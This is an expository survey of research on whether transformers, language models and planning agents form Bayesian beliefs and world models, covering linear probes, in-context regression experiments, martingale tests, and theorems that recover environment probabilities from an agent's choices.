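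Later work has applied transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to harder inference problems. Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025), in *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?*, trained transformers to take a dataset as input and return samples from a posterior. On real datasets, the samples were similar in quality to those from standard methods that start afresh on each dataset. Because the network outputs these samples directly, researchers can check the posterior without examining the network's internals.

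### Belief states in a transformer

A coin's bias stays the same during an episode, but many processes have a hidden state that changes. A *hidden Markov model* moves at random among hidden states and emits a symbol, or *token*, at each move. One example emits a 0, then a 1, then a 0 or 1 at random, and then repeats the cycle.

An observer who knows the cycle but not where it started has a belief about the current position. After "01", the next token must be the random one, so 0 and 1 are equally likely. After "10", the observer also gives each token a probability of one half, here because the next token is either the fixed 0 or the fixed 1 and the observer doesn't know which. If the next token is 0 in both cases, "010" must continue with a 0 and "100" with a 1. A forecaster that merged the two beliefs because they give the same next-token probabilities would therefore make mistakes one step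 later.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for such beliefs in small transformers trained to predict the next token. At each position, a transformer has a list of numbers, the *residual stream*, which each layer modifies. One of the processes that generated the training data, called Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. A belief about which state the process is in can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and the beliefs that an ideal observer can reach form a fractal.

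To find this pattern, they used a *linear probe*. For every input they recorded the network's activations *a*, a list of 64 numbers, and calculated the correct belief *b*. They used linear regression to find the matrix *W* and vector *c* that made *Wa* + *c* as close to *b* as possible. The estimated beliefs reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. The fit was poor at the start of training and improved as the network's predictions improved. The fit was still good when they fitted the probe to 20 percent of the data and tested it on the rest. When they assigned the beliefs to the wrong inputs, the probe placed every point near the centre of the triangle.

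In Mess3, however, each belief has its own next-token probabilities, related to it by a linear formula, so a probe would give the same result on a network that represented only those probabilities. A second process separates the two explanations because many of its 36 possible beliefs have identical next-token probabilities. It emits two random bits and then a third that indicates whether they differ. Shai and colleagues compared the distances between beliefs in the network's representation with the correct distances and found an *R*² of 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The distances between next-token probabilities gave only 0.31. The full pattern appeared only when the layers were taken together.

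Good prediction does not force a network to store beliefs in this linear form. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-set weights that solves the two-bits task perfectly without representing its beliefs linearly. They also say it is much less obvious for transformers than for recurrent networks that optimal prediction implies internal beliefs, because a transformer can look back at earlier tokens. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) cites their work for the stronger claim that transformers that minimise their loss *must* represent the whole distribution over future tokens. In that paper's account of how the pattern could arise, attention, which combines information from different positions, moves information within the triangle of beliefs.

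### Information that a network contains and information it uses

Even if a probe can recover a belief from a network, the network may not use that belief. For example, the earlier program counts heads minus tails and follows the majority. The log posterior odds are a linear function of that count, so a linear probe would recover them perfectly, although the program contains neither a prior nor the coins' probabilities.

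Shuffling the labels, as Shai and colleagues did, rules out another error. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) explains that a flexible enough probe might fit any target, so it randomly reassigns the beliefs among the activations, refits the probe and tests it on correctly matched data. If the probe passes this test before shuffling but fails it afterward, it must be finding a real connection between activations and beliefs, though that connection may play no part in the network's predictions.

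Researchers have to change the activations to find out whether it does. Shai and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested whether their networks used the beliefs for Bayesian updating. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) changed the activations of six openly available language models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. These models had learned from ordinary text rather than from hidden Markov models, so they had to work out each process from the prompt (*in-context learning*).

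Each prompt was a sequence of 20,000 letters from one of 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of which the researchers had newly designed. Predictions improved quickly over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. From letter 15,000 on, linear probes recovered the correct beliefs with an *R*² that peaked between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the process. The researchers then edited the part of the activations that the probe had identified. Predictions became substantially worse when the edit inserted an unrelated belief, but stayed about as good as the unaltered model's when the edit kept the belief appropriate. These edits are much better evidence than a probe alone that the information affects what the network predicts.

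But the models' predictions did not use all the information that a probe could decode from their activations. For four representative processes, the final predictions of the largest Qwen model were about as accurate as those of an ideal forecaster who remembers only the last 4 to 11 letters. When Balcells and colleagues trained a separate readout on the activations of the middle layers, it usually predicted better than the model did.

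The models could also predict all 40 processes well, so we can't tell from the study how often a language model comes close to Bayesian prediction. Even on some of these processes, the smallest Gemma model did no better than a forecaster who remembers one letter. The probes test beliefs about hidden states after the model has seen thousands of letters from a single process, not the prior over processes that the model started with.

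### Networks that depart from their training prior

A trainer can draw only finitely many tasks, so the known prior could be either the list of tasks the network was trained on or the wider distribution they were drawn from. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that distinguishes the two.

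Each task was a set of eight weights drawn from a normal distribution. A transformer received up to 16 examples of a task, each with eight inputs and an output equal to their weighted sum plus noise. It had to predict each output from that example's inputs and the earlier examples. The researchers trained it only on a list of *M* tasks fixed in advance.

A Bayesian whose prior covers only the *M* listed tasks estimates the weights by averaging those of the listed tasks, with tasks that fit the examples better counting for more. A Bayesian whose prior is the normal distribution uses *ridge regression*, a standard method that fits the examples while pulling the weights towards zero. Suppose there is a single weight, the listed values are 0 and 1, and a new task has the value 0.7. As examples accumulate, the Bayesian with the list becomes certain that the weight is 1, while the ridge regression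 estimate approaches 0.7.

When trained on up to about 64 tasks, the network behaved like the Bayesian with the list, doing well on those tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks it moved towards ridge regression. With 32,768, it predicted new tasks about as well as ridge regression did, while the Bayesian with the list still did clearly worse on them.

More training did not lead the network to learn the list when there were many tasks. With 32,768 tasks, it had trained on each one about 3,900 times, compared with two million times when there were 64. Doubling and quadrupling the number of sequences per task made the network more like the Bayesian with the list below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Above the threshold, it made the network more like ridge regression, even though the list allowed a lower training loss. The threshold was lower for smaller networks and stayed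 the same when training lasted four times as long. The network also predicted new tasks better than a Bayesian whose prior replaced each listed task with an optimally wide cloud around it, so it was not simply blurring tasks that it could not tell apart.

Raventós and colleagues call this learning "non-Bayesian", but it is non-Bayesian only relative to the prior over the listed training tasks. Ridge regression is Bayes-optimal for the normal prior. An observer who knew nothing about the training would find a supporting prior for the network, but it would be the wrong prior for the training objective. The argument that training produces a Bayesian with the training prior remains valid, but its assumption that training reaches the lowest possible loss is false here.

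Details of the network and its training also affect the prior. Adding weight decay, which penalises large network weights, lowered the threshold, while making a small network larger raised it. Knowing only the training tasks therefore isn't enough to be sure which prior a network's behaviour will fit. The threshold grew only in proportion to the number of weights in a task, from roughly 16,000 tasks for eight weights to 65,000 for 32.

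### Do language models learn like Bayesians?

For a language model trained on a large part of the internet, nobody can write down the list of tasks or the distribution behind it. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) avoids this problem with a test that doesn't require knowing the prior.

Falck and colleagues imagine a drug trial with 100 patients, of whom 50 have finished. If the order of the patients doesn't matter, the data are *exchangeable*, and a Bayesian gives patient 51 and patient 75 the same probability of recovering. The Bayesian can also imagine results for patients 51 to 74, update on them as if they were real, and predict patient 75. Averaged over all the imagined results, the prediction must stay the same, because imagining data provides no new information. They call this the *martingale property*.

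They gave language models sequences of simulated results to continue and compared the continuations with those of a reference Bayesian. The models were Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all from 2023 or earlier. After seeing 50 coin flips, most models passed when they generated 25 more, though GPT-4 was the main exception. Failures were more frequent when the models generated 100 more. With normally distributed numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test, and GPT-3.5 deviated in other tests. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed a task that described symptoms and diseases in words. The choice of reference prior hardly mattered for the coins, because after 50 flips even very different priors led to similar predictions.

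Falck and colleagues conclude that these results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. Some of the failures may simply reflect errors that accumulate over long continuations. If a model has a 1 percent chance of error at each step, it will make at least one error in 22 percent of continuations of length 25, but in 63 percent of those of length 100. Falck and colleagues discuss this problem and therefore concentrate on short continuations. They also suggest that the extra training in following instructions may have made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 worse at this task.

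The conclusion also depends on which priors are allowed. A Bayesian who believes that a sequence alternates will, after "0101", predict 0 for the next step and 1 for the step after that, so it fails the test. Such a belief isn't absurd for a system that learned from text, where order nearly always matters. But if any prior were allowed, the hypothesis could not fail, because a language model's next-token probabilities define a distribution over whole sequences, and its forecasts are optimal for a prior that is certain of that distribution. Such a prior resembles the earlier dogmatic priors, which simply repeated the agent's policy. Falck and colleagues make the hypothesis testable by requiring exchangeability, which is reasonable when the experimenter knows that order is irrelevant and wants a model that ignores it.

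Passing the martingale test would not have settled the matter either. A forecaster that sets the probability of heads to its observed frequency satisfies the martingale property, but no prior over the coin's bias supports its forecasts.

The later results of Balcells and colleagues don't directly contradict these failures. They tested newer models on processes where order matters, and measured the models' beliefs after at least 15,000 letters instead of 50 to 100 observations. They also found that a probe does worse early in a sequence, which fits the idea that models come closer to Bayesian prediction as the context grows. Together with older experiments on small networks, their study gives good reason to think that networks can learn to track beliefs, and some reason to think that language models do so for certain processes. It doesn't justify treating every language model prediction as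 a Bayesian update, and Falck and colleagues give concrete cases where that would be a mistake.

Similar tests are harder to run on agents that choose actions. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) derives a martingale property for these agents. When an agent simulates further experience from its own posterior, its action probabilities should on average stay the same. But DPT, a standard type of transformer for such problems, produces only actions. The property can't be tested on it directly because it can't generate the simulated observations. The paper introduces two variants that can generate these observations.

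### Outside the training distribution

Optimality does not constrain what a network does after a sequence that never occurs in training, such as three zeros in a row from the cycle of 0, 1 and a random bit, because that history has probability zero. Predicting what the network will do there requires knowing how it generalises. Ortega and colleagues point out that the same is true of any sequence longer than those in training, so the success of Mikulik and colleagues' networks at 30 steps doesn't follow from their optimality at 20.

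Training constrains a network's predictions on rare sequences almost as little as on impossible ones. Suppose a network trains on coins that land heads with probability 0.8 or 0.2, each half the time. After 18 alternating flips, both coins are equally likely, so the correct probability of heads is 0.5. If the network instead expects the alternation to continue and gives heads a probability of 0.99, its expected loss at that point rises by about 2.3 bits. But this exact sequence turns up about seven times in 100 million, so the error adds less than a millionth of a bit to the average loss. A user who entered the sequence would notice the error, but a trainer who looked only at the average loss would not.

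In the regression experiment, more training made the networks worse at new tasks when there were few training tasks, and better when the number of training tasks was above the threshold. The training loss measured only performance on the listed tasks, so it can't explain why the networks above the threshold generalised so well. Raventós and colleagues attribute this to some form of implicit regularisation, meaning a tendency of the training process to favour certain solutions over others that fit the training data at least as well.

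Even a network that remained perfectly Bayesian might behave badly in unfamiliar situations. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) notes that Bayes-optimal agents are neutral about *ambiguity*: they act in a new situation as if they knew the relevant probabilities. Such an agent would be equally willing to bet on red from an urn it knows to be half red and from an urn it knows nothing about, if its prior for the unknown urn also averages one half. People usually prefer the known urn, and similar caution could be useful in an agent whose mistakes are dangerous. The researchers changed the training procedure to produce this caution, and their agents did start to act differently when they lacked knowledge. An observer who tried to explain all of such an agent's bets with a single prior could fail, even though the agent was behaving as its trainers intended.

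## Agents competent at many goals: theorems that recover predictions from behaviour

Observers usually don't know which tasks shaped an agent, so they have no known prior to compare it with. They can still give the agent many different goals and see how well it does. Several recent theorems replace admissibility with a stronger premise, that the agent has low regret on a large family of goals. They conclude that anyone who can query the agent could work out how its environment behaves.

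Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved an early result of this kind in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024). If an agent can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment, it must have learned a causal model, which predicts what happens when someone intervenes. For example, a barometer's needle and the air pressure move together, so an agent that only watches them can predict either from the other. If someone pushes the needle by hand, an agent will keep making good decisions only if it treats the pressure as moving the needle and not the reverse.

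*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the goals. It points out that this requires strictly less knowledge than adapting to changes in the environment. To plan for any goal, an agent needs only the probability of each next state given the current state and its action. When two things change at the same moment, those probabilities are almost always compatible with either one causing the other. An agent could therefore be competent at every goal without having learned whether pressure moves a gauge's needle or the needle changes the pressure, unless pushing the needle is one of its own actions.

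Even a complete set of these probabilities does not answer every causal question. Nayebi describes two systems that we can picture as machines with two buttons and a lamp. In both, either button lights the lamp half the time. In the first machine, a hidden coin decides the result whichever button is pressed, while in the second, the other button would always have given the opposite result. The two machines support the same predictions, so we cannot tell from an agent's competence with them what would have happened if it had pressed the other button.

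Richens and colleagues' 2025 theorem recovers facts about the agent's actual environment. They contrast it with representation theorems such as Savage's, because one can sometimes fit beliefs and utilities to an agent that acts at random and has learned nothing. Supporting priors have the same weakness, since they exist even for an agent that never looks at its evidence.

The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, and that the agent always sees the current state. Every state must be reachable from every other, which rules out irreversible traps. A goal is a series of sub-goals, such as "eventually reach the door, then press the button", or a choice between several such series. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest series. The agent follows a deterministic policy with a *failure rate* of at most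 δ, meaning that its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The theorem assumes nothing about the agent's priors, rationality or training.

### Betting on the number of successes

Suppose a robot can press a button that opens a door with probability 0.3. An observer who doesn't know this number gives the robot a goal it can achieve in two ways. It can raise its left arm, press the button ten times, and have the door open at most *k* times. Or it can raise its right arm, press the button ten times, and have the door open more than *k* times. The robot cannot influence how often the door opens, so it has to choose the arm that gives it the better chance.

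| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* openings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

An optimal robot raises its right arm when *k* is 0, 1 or 2, and its left arm when *k* is 3 or more. The observer finds the smallest *k* at which the robot raises its left arm, subtracts a half, and divides by the number of presses. With 10 presses, the estimate is (3 − 0.5)/10 = 0.25. With 100 presses, the robot switches arms at *k* = 30 and the estimate is 0.295.

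A robot with a failure rate of 0.2 has to switch at the same point. With a failure rate of 0.5, it may raise its left arm at *k* = 2, because 0.38 is more than half of 0.62, and its right arm at *k* = 3, because 0.35 is more than half of 0.65. But it can't raise its left arm at *k* = 1 or its right arm at *k* = 4, so the observer's estimate will be 0.15, 0.25 or 0.35.

The observer repeats this for each combination of state, action and outcome. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 such combinations. With 100 attempts each, trying every *k* takes 202,000 questions, or about 14,000 if the observer halves the range of *k* with each question. The robot doesn't have to carry out the plans, because its first action shows which way it would bet.

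To bound the error, let *p* be the true probability, *n* the number of attempts and *k*\* the switching point. Given the failure rate, the number of successes must have a probability of at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ) of being *k*\* or less, and the same probability of being *k*\* or more. Chebyshev's inequality, in its one-sided form, states that a random quantity is at least *t* standard deviations above its mean with probability at most 1/(1 + *t*²), and likewise below it. Putting these together, *k*\* lies within 1/√(1 − δ) standard deviations of the mean *np*. Dividing by *n* gives

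|*k*\*/*n* − *p*| ≤ √(*p*(1 − *p*) / (*n*(1 − δ))).

For the door, with 100 presses and a failure rate of 0.5, the error is at most 0.065. With 1,000 presses it is at most 0.046, even if the failure rate is 0.9. The choices of such an unreliable agent are still informative because some bets are almost certain to lose. The door will open about 300 times in 1,000 presses, and the chance of more than 400 openings is less than one in a billion, so a robot that bet on more than 400 would fall far below a tenth of the best possible success rate. When the failure rate δ is small and the number of presses *n* is large, the error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√*n* plus a term in 1/*n*.

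The agent need not have learned about rare events. If the door opens once in 200 presses, then it will probably not open in 100 presses. An optimal robot bets on "at most 0", and it would make the same bet if the probability of opening were anything below about 0.7 percent per press.

### Experiments with planning agents

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure, in which the agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents took between 500 and 10,000 random steps in it, estimated its probabilities from this experience, and used the estimates to plan. The procedure used only the agents' choices. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities across ten agents for each amount of experience.

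| Maximum goal depth | 500 steps of experience | 3,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.097 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.063 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.058 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals halved the error for the most experienced agents but hardly reduced it for the least experienced. This is probably because deeper goals give a more precise measurement of an agent's own estimates, and the least experienced agents' estimates were poor after 500 steps.

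All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's bound on the error did not apply to them. The procedure still worked when their average regret was low, which suggests that the premise is stricter than it needs to be. However, all of these agents planned with an explicit model. The experiment shows that an outsider can extract a model the agent already has, but it doesn't test whether an agent trained without a model would acquire one.

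### Why one-step goals are not enough

Suppose the robot receives only goals that must come true at the next step, such as "make the door open now". It presses the button if pressing is more likely than waiting to open the door. An observer who sees it press the button learns that pressing works at least as well as waiting, but the door's chance of opening could be 0.01 for both actions, or 0.99 for both. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect record on such goals puts no bound on any single transition probability. In an environment where all actions have the same effects, every choice is optimal, whatever the probabilities are.

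They conclude that agents need a world model only for goals with several steps. But the one-step goals fail here because they only compare one action with another. The ten-press goal works because it compares the door's chance of opening with a scale of known numbers. A lottery with a known chance of winning could provide the same comparison in a single step.

### Agents that randomise

Many trained agents choose their actions partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to them. A robot that tosses a fair coin to choose an arm succeeds half the time whatever *k* is, which is at least half the best possible rate. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 therefore need not have learned anything about the door, so Cifuentes has to assume a rate below 0.5. The observer then looks for the point at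 which the robot becomes more likely to choose the left arm than the right. For the door, with 100 presses and a failure rate of 0.2, the error is at most 0.08, compared with 0.05 for a deterministic robot.

Cifuentes also shows that goals with only two sequences are enough. "At most *k* openings" is shorthand for a list of all the sequences that qualify, and for 20 presses the two halves of the goal list over a million sequences between them. In a two-sequence goal, the robot might have to choose between making the door open *r* times in a row and having it stay shut ten times in a row. An optimal robot prefers two openings (a chance of 0.09) to ten failures (0.7¹⁰, or 0.028), but it prefers ten failures to three openings (0.027). An observer who sees these two choices can calculate that the probability of the door opening on each press lies between 0.245 and 0.302.

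As the number of attempts *n* grows, the error of this method shrinks in proportion to (log *n*)/*n*, but the premise that the robot is nearly optimal becomes impossible to check by experiment. For example, the chance that the door stays shut 100 times in a row is about 3 in 10 million billion.

### How often a competent agent bets wrongly

Nayebi replaces the requirement of a low failure rate on every goal with a low average. His argument starts from a single bet at even odds. The agent bets on whether an event will happen, and wins if it is right. Let the event's probability differ from one half by a margin *m*, so the better bet wins with probability ½ + *m* and the worse one with probability ½ − *m*. If the agent makes the worse bet with probability *w*, it wins with probability

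(1 − *w*)(½ + *m*) + *w*(½ − *m*) = ½ + *m* − 2*mw*.

Nayebi measures regret as a fraction of the best possible chance of winning, so the agent's regret is 2*mw*/(½ + *m*), which equals *w* × 4*m*/(1 + 2*m*). The factor multiplying *w* grows with *m*, so if the margin is at least γ, *w* is at most the regret divided by 4γ/(1 + 2γ).

At a margin of 0.25 the divisor is 2/3, so the probability of a wrong bet is at most 1.5 times the regret. Suppose the agent's average regret over many bets is 0.02. If we set the wrong-bet probability to zero for every bet with a margin below 0.25, its average over all bets is at most 0.03. If half of all bets have a margin of at least 0.25, the average over those bets is at most 0.06. If only 3 percent do, the bound is 1, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

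Bets close to even odds reveal little about the agent. When the event has a probability of 0.51, an agent that always bets against it has a regret of only 0.04.

This argument, applied to the goals about *k* successes in *n* attempts, recovers transition probabilities from randomised agents with low average regret. With a margin of 0.25 and a regret of 0.02, the average error is at most about 1.7/√*n* + 0.03. The second term does not shrink as *n* grows, and the theorem of Richens and colleagues has no such term. An agent with an average regret of 0.02 might fail completely at one goal in 50, for instance at every goal involving a particular door, and longer goals would not reveal what it had failed to learn.

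### When the agent cannot see the state

The theorem of Richens and colleagues applies only to agents that see the full state of the environment, and they left the case of partial observation open. Cifuentes proves that his version for randomised agents still holds when the agent sees only partial or misleading signs of its state. He acknowledges that the result is odd, because it holds even if the agent sees nothing. The goals still refer to the true states, and the agent has unlimited time, so it can move at random until it has pressed the right button the required number of times. It may achieve a goal without any sign that it has done so. Its only informed decision is the first one, when it bets on "at most *k*" or "more than *k*".

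If the goals referred to what the agent observes, a blind agent could be optimal without learning anything about its environment. Cifuentes also thinks the result might fail if slow success counted for less than fast success, because random wandering would no longer be optimal.

Nayebi defines success by observations instead. A *test* consists of a fixed series of actions and an event in the observations that follow, such as "the next flip is heads". The agent bets on whether the event will happen, and its bet doesn't affect the outcome. The probability of the event depends on the history so far. The earlier bound on wrong bets still applies, so an agent with low average regret must usually bet on the more likely outcome when the margin is large.

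Even-odds bets show only which outcome is more likely. In Nayebi's example, the agent will see either endless zeros, with probability *r*, or endless ones. Any event the agent could bet on has a probability of 0, 1 − *r*, *r* or 1. Whether *r* is 0.6 or 0.9, the best policy is to bet on the event if endless zeros would make it true, and against it otherwise. Even perfect bets on every possible test therefore can't show whether *r* is 0.6 or 0.9.

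The observer can recover the number by letting the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. If the event has a probability of 0.72 and there are ten lotteries, with chances of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, an optimal agent turns down the seven lotteries with chances up to 0.65 and enters the other three. The observer estimates the event's probability as the share of lotteries the agent turns down, which is 0.7.

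Small errors in an agent's probability barely reduce its chance of winning, which limits how precisely an observer can recover the true probability from its choices. If the agent acts as though the probability were *q* when it is really *p*, it chooses wrongly only for lotteries whose chance of winning lies between the two, and each wrong choice reduces its own chance of winning by the difference between the lottery's chance and *p*. With many evenly spaced lotteries, the average loss is (*q* − *p*)²/2, so an error of 0.14 reduces the chance of winning by only about 0.01 on average. For *K* lotteries, Nayebi proves that the mean squared error is at most twice the average regret plus 1/(4*K*²). With ten lotteries and an average regret of 0.01, the bound is 0.0225, which allows a typical error of 0.15. Using 100 lotteries would lower the bound only to about 0.02, so lowering it much further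 requires a more competent agent.

Nayebi also shows that we can sometimes use these bets to recover how predictions should change after each observation. This requires every correct prediction to be a linear function of the correct predictions for a finite set of tests. The recovered rule describes the environment, and an agent's bets could fit the rule even if the agent doesn't apply it.

### Treating the environment as a hidden state

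The theorems so far have no prior over environments, because each agent faces a single environment. But we can combine a class of environments into one, whose state has a fixed, hidden part that records which member of the class the agent is in. This part is drawn at random before the agent acts, and the distribution it is drawn from is a prior over the class. The agent's belief state is then a posterior over environments.

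The theorems of Richens and colleagues and of Cifuentes do not cover the combined environment, because they require every state to be reachable from every other and an agent in environment 1 can never reach environment 2. Nayebi's results on tests do not need that assumption.

In the earlier example, a coin lands heads with probability 0.8 in environment 1 and 0.2 in environment 2, and the prior is even. One agent sees heads, heads, heads, tails. Another sees heads, tails, tails, tails. The posterior probability of environment 1 is 0.94 for the first agent and 0.06 for the second, so the next flip lands heads with probability 0.76 or 0.24. Both agents saw tails last, so if they remember only the last flip, they will bet on heads with the same probability. Whatever that probability is, their chances of betting wrongly add up to 1, and their average regret is at least 0.35.

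Nayebi's theorem on memory generalises this argument. Suppose an observer repeatedly draws two histories that end in the same observation, together with a test. A draw exposes a gap in the agent's memory if the agent is in the same memory state after both histories but the test has a probability of at least 0.75 after one and at most 0.25 after the other. The average regret over these draws is at least 1/3. So if the agent's average regret over all draws is 0.02, at most 6 percent of them expose a gap.

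A similar result covers evaluations that mix several regimes. If two regimes call for opposite bets on the same test, by a wide enough margin and often enough, the agent's memory has to distinguish them. Nayebi compares these lasting internal variables to animals' moods and drives, but he claims only that they influence behaviour across many tasks, not that they involve experience.

The memory theorem requires much less than a full posterior. If *b* is the posterior probability of environment 1, the probability of any event in later flips is *b* times its probability in environment 1 plus (1 − *b*) times its probability in environment 2. Changing *b* from 0.8 to 0.99 therefore changes that probability by at most 0.19. The theorem applies only to tests whose probabilities differ by at least 0.5, so at this margin it never requires the agent to distinguish posteriors of 0.8 and 0.99. It does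 require the agent to distinguish 0.8 from 0.2, if the observer includes suitable tests. An agent that keeps a verbatim record of every flip also meets the requirement, even if it has inferred nothing from the record.

The prior affects which bets count as right. Suppose the evaluator draws environment 2 in 99 percent of cases instead of half. After heads, heads, heads, tails, the posterior probability of environment 1 is then 0.14, and the next flip lands heads with probability 0.28. An agent that bets on heads was right under the even prior and is wrong under this one, although its policy and memory are the same. The theorem takes the prior as given. The evaluator chooses it, much as a trainer chooses how often each task comes up, rather than inferring it from the admissibility of the agent's policy.

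An observer who wants the agent's own prior needs a different premise. Richens and colleagues describe a variant of their theorem in which the agent is nearly optimal relative to its own model, right or wrong. The same procedure then recovers that model. To extend this idea to the coins, the observer can offer the agent choices between a bet on heads and lotteries before the first flip. An agent that takes the coins' biases as given and has a prior of *p* on environment 1 expects heads with probability 0.2 + 0.6*p*. If it prefers the bet to the lottery with a 0.55 chance of winning but not to the one with a 0.65 chance, its prior lies between 0.58 and 0.75.

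This would let us recover the prior, provided a win is worth the same to the agent in both environments. But the variant assumes that the agent has a model and chooses consistently with it. An agent's actual competence is weaker evidence for a particular prior, as with the majority vote over nine flips.

### Extracting a model and using one

Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows that a general agent cannot be trained without learning a world model. They use "learning" to mean that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct the environment's probabilities. They state that they have not shown that the agent uses this information, for instance to plan.

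Two robots illustrate the gap. One stores the number 0.3 for the door, calculates each arm's chance of success, and raises the better one. The other has learned a separate score for each combination of goal and arm by trial and error, and raises the arm with the higher score. Both switch arms at *k* = 3, so an outsider would extract the same estimate from both. But the second robot never calculates or stores the chance that the door will open, and only the outsider's procedure calculates it.

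Separate scores are less plausible when there are many goals, because the second robot needs scores for every goal, while the first needs only one number per transition. But ruling out the second robot also requires an assumption about memory, as ruling out look-up tables does.

Richens and colleagues also argue that the model must be present in the activations of any sufficiently general agent, because they determine its policy. But the outsider recovers the model by combining answers for thousands of different goals, and a network has different activations for each. During any one goal, the activations need only enough information to choose the next action. The complete model may exist only in the network's fixed weights, which determine its behaviour on every goal, so a probe that reads the activations during a single task might not find it.

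An experimenter can test whether an agent uses a model by changing the model. If someone changes the first robot's 0.3 to 0.6, its switching point for ten presses moves from 3 to 6, and its answers about 100 presses change to match. But changing one of the second robot's scores affects only one goal. The edits to language models' beliefs in the previous section were experiments of this kind.

Richens and colleagues warn that such tests can be circular, because requiring an agent to respond sensibly to interventions comes close to assuming that it has a causal model. This is a fair objection to a proof that takes the sensible response as a premise, but a weaker one to an experiment, where the agent may not respond sensibly.

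A theorem can also draw conclusions about an agent's internal structure by assuming some of that structure. Suppose an agent has two parts. The first receives the evidence and passes on a message, and the second receives only that message and, later, the goal. Since the first part doesn't yet have the goal, its message has to contain whatever any of the possible goals might require. John Wentworth's strengthened version of the Good Regulator Theorem uses this arrangement, and the memory in Nayebi's theorem plays a similar role. The conclusion applies to a real component of the agent, but only if the agent is built that way.

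Nayebi also compares the memories of different agents, under the further assumption that they store only the distinctions the tests require. If two such agents have vanishing regret on the same tests, their memory states must match up to relabelling. The coin-flipping networks described earlier probably break this assumption, since they seem to have stored more distinctions than their task required.

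Another criticism is that choosing between "at most 3 openings" and "more than 3" is very close to answering a question about how likely the door is to open. A robot that delivers parcels well may never face a choice that depends on whether a door opens 20 or 30 percent of the time. Richens and colleagues reply in part that their proof needs only a small subset of goals, and that other sets of tasks would probably also work. But it remains to be shown that ordinary useful tasks form such a set.

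They hope the procedure will make powerful agents safer by letting people extract predictions about environments that the agents have learned better than we have. An observer could not easily check the theorem's premise there, because measuring regret means finding the best possible policy, which usually takes a model of the environment. The researchers had such a model in their experiments because they had generated the environment themselves. In an unfamiliar environment, the observer would have to test the extracted predictions directly, by checking whether the door opens about three times in ten.
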